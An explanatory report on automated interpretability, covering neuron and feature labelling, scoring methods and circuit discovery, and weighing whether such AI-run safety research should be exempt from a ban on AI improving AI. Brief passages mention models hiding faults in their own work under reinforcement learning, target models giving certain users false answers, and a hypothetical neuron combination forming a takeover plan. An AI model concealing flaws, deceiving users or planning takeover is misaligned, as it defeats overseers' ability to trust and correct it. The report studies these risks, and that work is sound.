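# Automated interpretability as a test case for exempting AI-driven safety research from limits on AI improving AI

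## What would be exempted, and why is interpretability the test case?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how trained models work on the inside. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text by adjusting billions of numbers, and no engineer decides what any of them is for. Its developers can therefore see it produce a correct or harmful answer without knowing how it did so. Much interpretability work is slow and repetitive, and researchers have begun to hand it to language models. In automated interpretability, an AI system (the interpreter) forms, tests or writes explanations of a model (the target).

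Some proposed regulations would forbid or slow AI systems that improve AI systems, and a common suggestion is to exempt safety research. Automated interpretability is the most natural candidate for such an exemption, but also an awkward one, because it uses an AI system to do AI research. Judging the exemption requires some idea of what the AI system doing the interpreting works on.

### The parts of a language model

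Suppose that a target receives the words "The Colosseum is in the city of" and outputs "Rome". The target processes the words through a series of layers, each with thousands of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, which are fixed once training ends, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In the most basic design, this function turns negative sums into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input. In this invented example, one neuron might have an activation of 6.1 at the word "Colosseum" and 0 at the word "banana".

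A neuron with high activations on text about ancient Rome usually has high activations on other text too, such as mentions of cement mixers or Latin legal phrases. A common explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in a model's activations that stand for concepts. A feature can be a single neuron or a direction across many. Ancient Rome might correspond to one neuron being high, another moderately high and a third low, all at once. The feature's strength at a given word is then a weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

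To find such directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which they train to rewrite the target's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original activations from those few. Let x be the list of activations in a layer, f the list of feature strengths (none of them negative) and x̂ the rebuilt activations. In a common version, training reduces the quantity

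‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor, and the second is large when many features are active. The constant λ sets the balance between them. For a layer of 4,000 neurons and a dictionary of 60,000 features, perhaps 50 features would be active at the word "Colosseum", and one of those might also be active at "gladiator" and "Nero". The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so somebody has to look at the passages where a feature is strongly active and decide what it stands for.

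A circuit is the set of connected components inside a model that together produce a behaviour. In the example, one component might carry information from the word "Colosseum" to the end of the sentence, where another raises the score of "Rome" as the next word. A researcher can check this account by ablation, which means switching off a component or removing a direction to see what the model loses. If the target outputs "Paris" without its ancient Rome feature, the feature mattered. If it still outputs "Rome", either the account was wrong or the target has a second route to the answer. Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs, to change what it does. A researcher might add the ancient Rome direction while the target processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and see whether it outputs "Rome".

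The last tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one for falsehood, a researcher runs the target on many true and false statements ("The Colosseum is in Rome", "The Colosseum is in Oslo") and records the activations x for each. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for the false statements and negative for the true ones. If the probe works on new statements, the activations contain the information, but the target may not use it.

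AI systems do three kinds of work with these parts. In labelling, the interpreter receives passages in which a neuron or feature activates strongly and writes a short description, such as "references to ancient Rome". In circuit finding, it chooses components, ablates them and works out how they connect. In auditing, an agent questions or inspects a target model to find hidden or unwanted behaviour, such as giving certain users false answers about where the Colosseum is.

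### A rule against AI improving AI

Limits on AI improving AI could take many forms, but one simple rule, the improvement ban, is enough for testing an exemption. It forbids AI systems from doing work that makes AI systems more capable. Capabilities here are how well a model performs general tasks such as reasoning, coding and mathematics, and at what cost, so a cheaper model of equal skill counts as an improvement. Human researchers may still build better models under the ban.

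Supporters of a limit on AI improving AI want to break a feedback loop in which a model helps build a better model, which then helps even more. Progress could speed up until people can no longer follow it. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's maker Anthropic, defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic added that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

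Two worries about AI improving AI are speed and loss of understanding, since people who did not do the work themselves are less able to know what the system contains. Both came up at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also records the sceptical view that AI in research is a mundane extension of existing software tools. If the sceptics are right, a ban on AI improving AI would forbid something close to a better code editor.

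The strong sceptical position has become harder to hold. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

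It is unclear whether the 26% includes safety and interpretability work, because Raj gives it as a single figure for all AI R&D, with no separate share for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the index as a measure of how far "AI is building the next version of itself", which fits capabilities work better than it fits labelling features. But Anthropic also measured computing power, or compute, and reported safety compute as a share of the compute for AI R&D. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment (getting an AI system to do what its user wants), interpretability and evaluation as examples of that safety work. Interpretability is therefore part of AI R&D in the compute measurement at least, and it would be natural for the index to follow the same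 practice.

In a sample week in July 2026, safety took about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a ban on AI improving AI, with an exemption for safety, would have left about an eighth of that AI-run research in place. They cover only one week at one company, and Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a great deal of time without much compute. Anthropic's staff also found work that advanced safety and capability equally, and had to adopt a rule for it, which was to count its compute as capability.

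There is also evidence that AI labour speeds up AI progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which people still used largely as a research assistant. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

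*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputed METR's estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli argued that this compute accounts for part of the acceleration. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, with human and AI labour counted together. Under that formula, doubling labour alone speeds progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Counting the extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli saw this as a reason to restrict R&D compute. It also means that a ban on AI labour alone might slow progress by less than one would expect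 from METR's figure.

### Why exempt safety research at all?

Many people who favour slowing AI want the time for safety research, but few people are available to do it. The Transformer article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that roughly 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about 600 by 2025. Far more people and money go into making AI faster, smarter and cheaper. Several prominent researchers have concluded that AI must do safety work too. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then leading a team at OpenAI, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" because they believed people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic has argued that automating alignment research will be crucial. Greenblatt describes the companies'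 fear that humanity will be "left in the dust" without it.

These arguments assume that AI is also advancing capabilities. Under a ban on AI improving AI, safety research would no longer have to keep up with AI-driven progress, so it would need automated help less urgently. But human engineers would still be improving models, and exempted AI systems would help safety research catch up. The case for an exemption would therefore be weaker, though it would not disappear.

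The wording of the rule gives another reason for an exemption. The improvement ban covers work that makes AI systems more capable, and the CSET workshop similarly defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Read literally, neither covers an interpreter whose findings don't improve capabilities. But a laboratory has to decide whether to start the work before it knows the effects, which sometimes appear years later. If a wrong guess brought a penalty, a cautious laboratory would keep its AI systems out of safety research altogether. An exemption removes this uncertainty for the researcher, but everyone else then bears the risk that the research does improve capabilities.

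Critics doubt that AI systems can do safety research well enough to deserve special treatment. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". Greenblatt argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, discourages it from pointing out faults in its own work because doing so would reduce its reward. A model with blind spots could pass them to its successors, and because machines work quickly, the drift might take only months. A regulator who accepts even some of these criticisms has reason to exempt only work that somebody else can check.

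### What sets interpretability apart

Interpretability findings are easier to check than those of most safety research. If an interpreter labels a feature "references to ancient Rome", the feature should be strong at "gladiator" and weak at "banana". A second system can test such predictions on passages the interpreter never saw, and ablation and steering can test whether the feature affects what the target model does. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a future system would seek power or accept correction from its operators, so a fluent but mistaken paper on these questions by an AI system could pass for a good one. Interpretability tests are also limited, since a description may predict activations well and still miss what matters, but a regulator could ask for their results.

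Interpretability research also runs entirely on computers. It needs some compute and access to the target model's weights and activations, but no laboratory or volunteers. In principle, an AI system can carry a study from hypothesis to result while a log records every step. This makes the research easy to automate and fairly easy to inspect, but it doesn't show that the research is harmless, because capabilities research runs entirely on computers too.

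People probably find interpretability's output the most persuasive reason to exempt it. Labelling a target model's features produces a list of descriptions and doesn't change the model's capabilities. Companies already classify interpretability as safety research. Anthropic's *Research* page describes its interpretability team as studying the inner workings of language models "as a foundation for AI safety", and the compute measurement also counts interpretability as safety research. If an exemption for safety research cannot work for interpretability, it is hard to think of a field where it would work better.

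Whether the exemption works depends on how people use the explanations. Automated interpretability may only help people understand what a model contains, without making later models more capable. The exemption would then barely weaken the ban. But people might also use the insights to build better models, through changes to architecture, efficiency or training. Capability gains from safety work are called spillover, and if there is much of it, the exemption becomes a way around the ban.

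Information alone can speed up AI development, and Anthropic has acted on that belief. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment by citing commercial sensitivity and the risk that the full account would give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment was a safety evaluation and did not involve building anything. The parallel to interpretability is loose, because the assessment described a company's research practice and not the inside of a model.

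In a closer hypothetical case, an interpreter looking for the circuit behind "Rome" finds that a third of the components in one layer contribute nothing to any behaviour it tests. It reports this, and an engineer deletes those components, so the next model takes less compute to run. The interpreter only described the target, and a human, whom the ban does not bind, made the improvement.

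## How do language models label neurons and features, and how accurate are the labels?

Labels for a model's neurons and features are useful only if they are correct, whether the reader is a safety researcher or an engineer looking for parts of the model to delete. Language models write these labels quickly and fluently, but measuring how good the labels are is harder. Published figures range from under 2% to 95% because they come from different tests.

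### Explain, simulate, score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the original method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to interpret neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons.

For each neuron, GPT-4 first received a few passages that activated the neuron most strongly. Each passage was a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) with their activations, which the researchers had rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation, such as "references to ancient Rome". Next, a simulator, also GPT-4, received the explanation and some passages without activations, and predicted the activation at every token. Finally, the researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between the simulated and actual activations.

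Let aᵢ be the actual activation at token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their averages. The score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the actual ones. A score near 0 means the explanation did not help the simulator predict them. In an invented example, the sentence "The old Colosseum stood empty" has one token per word. The actual activations are 0, 0, 8, 1 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9, 0 and 0. The actual activations average 1.8, and the simulated ones average 2.

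| Token | Actual (a) | Simulated (s) | a − 1.8 | s − 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2 | 3.6 |
| old | 0 | 1 | −1.8 | −1 | 1.8 |
| Colosseum | 8 | 9 | 6.2 | 7 | 43.4 |
| stood | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −2 | 1.6 |
| empty | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2 | 3.6 |

The products add up to 54. The squared differences add up to 48.8 for the actual activations and 62 for the simulated ones, so r = 54 / √(48.8 × 62), or about 0.98. The simulator was slightly off on three of the five tokens, but it correctly predicted the highest activation on "Colosseum", which accounts for 43.4 of the 54.

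This dependence on peaks can give a poor label a high score. Suppose the neuron also responds to verbs of standing, at half the strength, so that its activation at "stood" is 4 instead of 1. The label misses this second pattern, but the score is still 0.85. Bills and colleagues scored labels on a mix of highest-activation passages and random ones, which penalises labels that are too broad. A second, weaker pattern can still go undetected because it seldom appears in either kind of passage.

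The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or 1.7%. Capturing half of the variance takes a correlation of about 0.7, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation. A neuron that scored badly may have had no simple pattern, but GPT-4 may also have missed the pattern, or described it correctly and then simulated it badly. The 1.7% therefore depends on GPT-4's ability as well as on how clear the neurons' patterns are.

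### Cheaper tests for features

The low scores were consistent with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that when a model has more concepts than neurons, the concepts share neurons. Anthropic researchers had found, in a paper on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, that small networks can learn to do this when each concept is useful only rarely. If large models do the same, a typical neuron has no good one-line description, and it makes more sense to label the features from a sparse autoencoder.

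A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, and testing just one feature's description by simulation requires a prediction for every token, or 640 predictions for ten passages of 64 tokens. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested descriptions with simpler questions.

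In detection, a judge model receives a feature's label and a set of passages, and predicts for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are highlighted, and the judge predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. The same label can score differently on the two tests. If a feature is active only on the names of Roman buildings, the label "text about ancient Rome" will do well in detection, because passages that name the buildings are usually about Rome. It will do worse in fuzzing, because the judge can't tell from the label that the feature is active on "Colosseum" but not on "emperor".

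Paulo and colleagues also tried tests that don't ask a judge for a yes or no. One converts the description and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and checks whether the passages with the active feature are closest to the description. Another checks whether a language model predicts those passages better after reading the description. Intervention scoring is their only test of a feature's effects. The researchers steer the target with the feature and check whether the description fits the altered text better than the original. A feature can score badly on every test of when it is active and still clearly affect what the target writes.

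"Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models" found that features from sparse autoencoders were much easier to describe than neurons, even when only each neuron's strongest activations were kept. It also found that an interpreter writes descriptions that hold in more contexts if it sees examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest.

### Models that put activations into words

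In all of these methods, the interpreter receives text, with the target's activations included only as numbers beside the words. A newer approach trains a model to take the activations themselves as input and describe them in ordinary language.

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. A researcher copies the activations from some point in the target and inserts them into the oracle's layers, where the activations for a word would normally be, then asks something like "Which city is this text about?" Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers, hoping the oracles will also answer new kinds of question correctly. Oracles are convenient because researchers don't have to build a dictionary of features first. But a wrong answer looks just like a right one, and an oracle may answer from general knowledge rather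 than from the activations. If the target has just processed the word "Colosseum", an oracle might answer "Rome" even if the target's activations contain no information about the city. Questions whose answers can't be guessed from the topic are a better test.

Natural language autoencoders can be trained without known answers. They work like sparse autoencoders, but with text in the middle instead of a few active features. One model reads the activations x and writes a description, and a second model reads only the description and produces a reconstruction x̂. Training rewards both models for making ‖x − x̂‖² small, so the text has to carry information about the activations.

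However, a description can be informative without being true. "A Roman crowd in the year 80" might lead to a better reconstruction than "a crowd", even if the passage gives no date and the target hasn't represented one. The two models could also settle on odd wordings that help the reconstruction but mislead a human reader. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the text as a whole is informative, but somebody still has to check its individual statements. Building either tool also means training a new model, so an exemption that covers only reading and writing about a target would cover neither.

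### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several groups went back to labelling neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an American interpretability startup, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to only a few experts.

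Neurons in this model differ from the basic kind, whose activation is never negative. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them through a function that acts as a gate, and multiplies the results:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second sum, u·x, can have either sign, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and each can have its own description.

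Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of the activations matter. For each token, they took the experts that the router had chosen and set the weakest 92.2% of their activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. The neurons they switched off were different for each token, so the result means that few neurons matter for any one token, not that 92% of them are useless. The loss is also an average, so a behaviour that appears once in a million tokens could disappear without changing it noticeably.

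They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, meaning the earlier components that caused the activation and the later ones that used it. Most neurons had one group, or one that affected the model far more than the others. Some had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In the simplest test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate strongly in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because a random passage seldom has anything to do with the neuron. For example, the label "American states" would pass for both a neuron that responds to Colorado and one that responds to American states in general.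 Distinguishing the two would require passages about other states, such as Texas or Ohio.

An accuracy of 95% would also be too low for finding rare events. Suppose that one passage in 1,000 strongly activates a neuron, and that the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that do and 5% of those that don't. In a million passages, it would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 that strongly activate the neuron and wrongly flag 49,950 of the others. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be ones that strongly activate the neuron.

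Another test is closer to the 2023 simulation, but it measures how the simulated activations affect the target's predictions. Ablating a neuron makes those predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues replaced the missing activations with ones that a model had simulated, token by token, from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have undone. For example, if ablation did 100 units of damage and the best possible replacement could undo 80, the simulated activations would undo about 58. The test covered only the strong activations.

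Their agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the neurons, because a description that only summarised the passages the agent had seen would be a poor guide to writing text that activated them more strongly.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The Goodfire paper was a technical companion to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata that had already caused a public argument. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, wrote that the field had misread its own evidence for superposition. He had started the 2023 project at OpenAI, and he recalled that it had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another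 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as mixing unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. He explains many other odd combinations by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as the model trains. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also credits changes in architecture with making image models easier to interpret.

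The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as the blogger thezvi pointed out while calling the essay a solid contribution, but many readers took them as a jump from one to the other. The Hindustan Times reported that Cammarata also did a new count for GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023, and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

| | 2023 project | New count of GPT-2 XL | Audit of Qwen3-32B |
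|---|---|---|---|
| Units | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| Interpreter | GPT-4 | Cammarata with recent AI tools | Cammarata with recent AI tools |
| Standard | A short explanation captures over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | Roughly 90% |

Most of the increase appears even when the same model is interpreted, so cleaner modern models can't be the main reason for it. Chance can't be the main reason either, since a sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The remaining explanations are better interpreters and a different scoring standard, and separating them would require running the 2023 scoring on the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL. Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately may also raise the Qwen figure, because a neuron with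 unrelated functions at its two poles counts as two clean units.

The standard used to judge a neuron makes a large difference. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include other sea voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. By his standard, the neuron has one main function with related offshoots. In the 2023 test, the label "the Titanic" would score lower whenever the neuron was active on a steam engine. Cammarata says his figure depends on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For strong activations alone, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons have no arbitrary mixtures. He also warns against treating any single score as precise.

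Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures of meanings. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

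Looking for a common theme after the fact is risky, because a clever reader can find one in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then suggests that Italy manufactures all of them. The neuron might detect Italian products, or somebody might have noticed a coincidence after enough searching.

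New examples can test whether the InceptionV1 neuron detects V shapes. If so, it should respond to pointed things unrelated to cats or cars, and it does respond to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables. It should not respond to rounder versions of the same kind of thing, and it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face. This makes the V-shape explanation much stronger than a theme that fits only the examples that suggested it. However, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata conceded part of the older reading in a revision on 30 October, saying that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

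Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a model could still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If she is right, labelling neurons directly is reasonable, but interpreting the information that passes between layers may still require a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

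### Do the results hold in other models?

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the team inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Seventeen were dense models, which don't divide their neurons into experts. The team let each model's loss rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep at each token.

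In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose roughly 20-fold, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in every dense family, including sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite.

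Whether larger models are becoming cleaner therefore depends on the purpose. The falling share suggests that each neuron is more selective. But the number of active neurons matters more for explaining how a model produced a particular word, and a full account of the largest Gemma 3 model would cover 286,000 activations per token.

The LessWrong team also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons to about 18%. When the team ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss. Either way, most activations are still left out.

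The team's other criticism is that neurons in experts may look unusually selective partly because the router controls which tokens they receive. In two mixture-of-experts models, the team grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The team has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on what the token is, or tested Cammarata's 90% claim by labelling neurons.

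In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, studied what a neuron contributes to the target model's output as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and researchers can estimate which words that vector makes more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

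The 1% measures whether a neuron contributes two things at the same time, so it doesn't correct Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that contributes one concept in recipes and another in legal text would pass that test. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. So researchers may be able to read a fact from a model even if it isn't stored in any one place.

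One example shows how a label can miss what a neuron does. A neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" to the output both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by the inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An earlier project had automatically described all 458,752 of this model's neurons, and its descriptions scored slightly better than human ones on the project's own test (0.61 against 0.55). But its description of this neuron doesn't mention John, because it covers only the inputs that activate the neuron.

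### What a label establishes

When a label has passed tests on new passages, we know that the neuron or feature is usually strongly active on a certain kind of text, which is enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

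A feature's label doesn't establish that the target model uses the feature to produce a particular answer. In a study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's output when they steered it on a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked as if they could be about blue, and telling them apart required a closer look at their examples and later effects. The study shows that a reader with only the labels could pick the wrong feature, but it doesn't show how often labels mislead, because the researchers chose these groups for being confusing.

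Weak activations are another gap in the labels. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends more on stronger activations and that they could describe these more precisely, which supports starting with them. But a 2.9% rise in loss means that the weaker activations also contribute to the model's predictions, and a safety researcher looking for rare behaviour can't assume that this contribution is unimportant.

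According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda's broader worry is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his hypothetical example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be accurate without revealing the plan, because it would depend on how the two neurons work together.

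## Can AI agents find and explain circuits?

Nanda worries that some neurons matter only in combination, which is a reason to study circuits. A researcher has to locate a circuit's components and then explain what each one does. Ordinary algorithms can do most of the locating, but explaining requires a person or a language model. A ban on AI systems doing this work would therefore mainly affect the explaining.

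### Removing one connection at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates locating circuits. The researcher first collects prompts that trigger the behaviour being studied. One test case used the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the small language model GPT-2 Small completes with 18 or a higher number. The researcher also needs corrupted prompts, similar sentences that don't call for the behaviour.

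Next, the researcher represents the model as a graph. The nodes are the blocks of neurons in each layer and the attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. An edge runs from a component to any later component that reads its output. At this level of detail GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards:

1. Choose a component and one edge leading into it.
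2. Replace what that edge carries with what it would carry on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's output has moved from the original.
4. If the extra movement is smaller than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other edges, then go on to the next component.

The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(w) is the probability that the full model gives to the next word w, and Q(w) the probability after the deletions, then

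D = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

In an invented example, the full model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90 and "Milan" 0.10 after "The Colosseum is in the city of". Removing one edge changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, so D is about 0.002. That is below a τ of 0.01, so ACDC deletes the edge. Removing a second edge as well changes both probabilities to 0.50 and raises D to about 0.37, so ACDC keeps the second edge.

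For the sentences about wars, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the earlier circuit. But ACDC's results depend on its settings. On two tiny models with known algorithms, it did poorly with corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros. In one case, the order in which ACDC tested the edges also changed the result. This can happen when two components do the same job. Deleting the first has little effect because the second still does the job, so the final circuit contains only one of them. Researchers studying an unfamiliar behaviour have no known circuit to check the settings against.

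### Estimating the effect

ACDC needs at least one experiment per edge, which is slow for a large model. A cheaper approach uses gradients. The gradient of an output score with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the score changes as the neuron's activation changes, and a single backward pass (one calculation through the network in reverse) gives it for every neuron at once. The estimated contribution of a neuron is

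attribution = activation × gradient

A neuron with an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.5 contributes an estimated 3 to the score. The estimate can be poor because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and switching a neuron off is a large change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with a popular gradient method at equal circuit sizes. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while the gradient method's recovered 2% to 15%. The gradient method scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which may not connect into a working path.

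Better gradient methods work well in some settings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". For each sentence, their method treats the curved functions inside the model as fixed multipliers, which makes the gradient a steadier guide. It needs one backward pass, while the standard method needed ten in their set-up. They tested the resulting circuits with two measures. Let m be the score of "are" minus the score of "is":

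faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because it can do the task alone and the rest of the model can't do it without the circuit. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000, came close to both scores. But verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and a circuit for deception or long-term planning could be much larger.

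### From a graph to an explanation

These methods can produce an attribution graph, a map of how a model arrived at its output on a particular prompt. Its nodes are the input words, the active neurons or features, and the most likely outputs. Each edge is weighted by how much one node contributed to another. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows that Dallas contributes to features for Texas, which then contribute to "Austin", so the model works out the state without writing it down.

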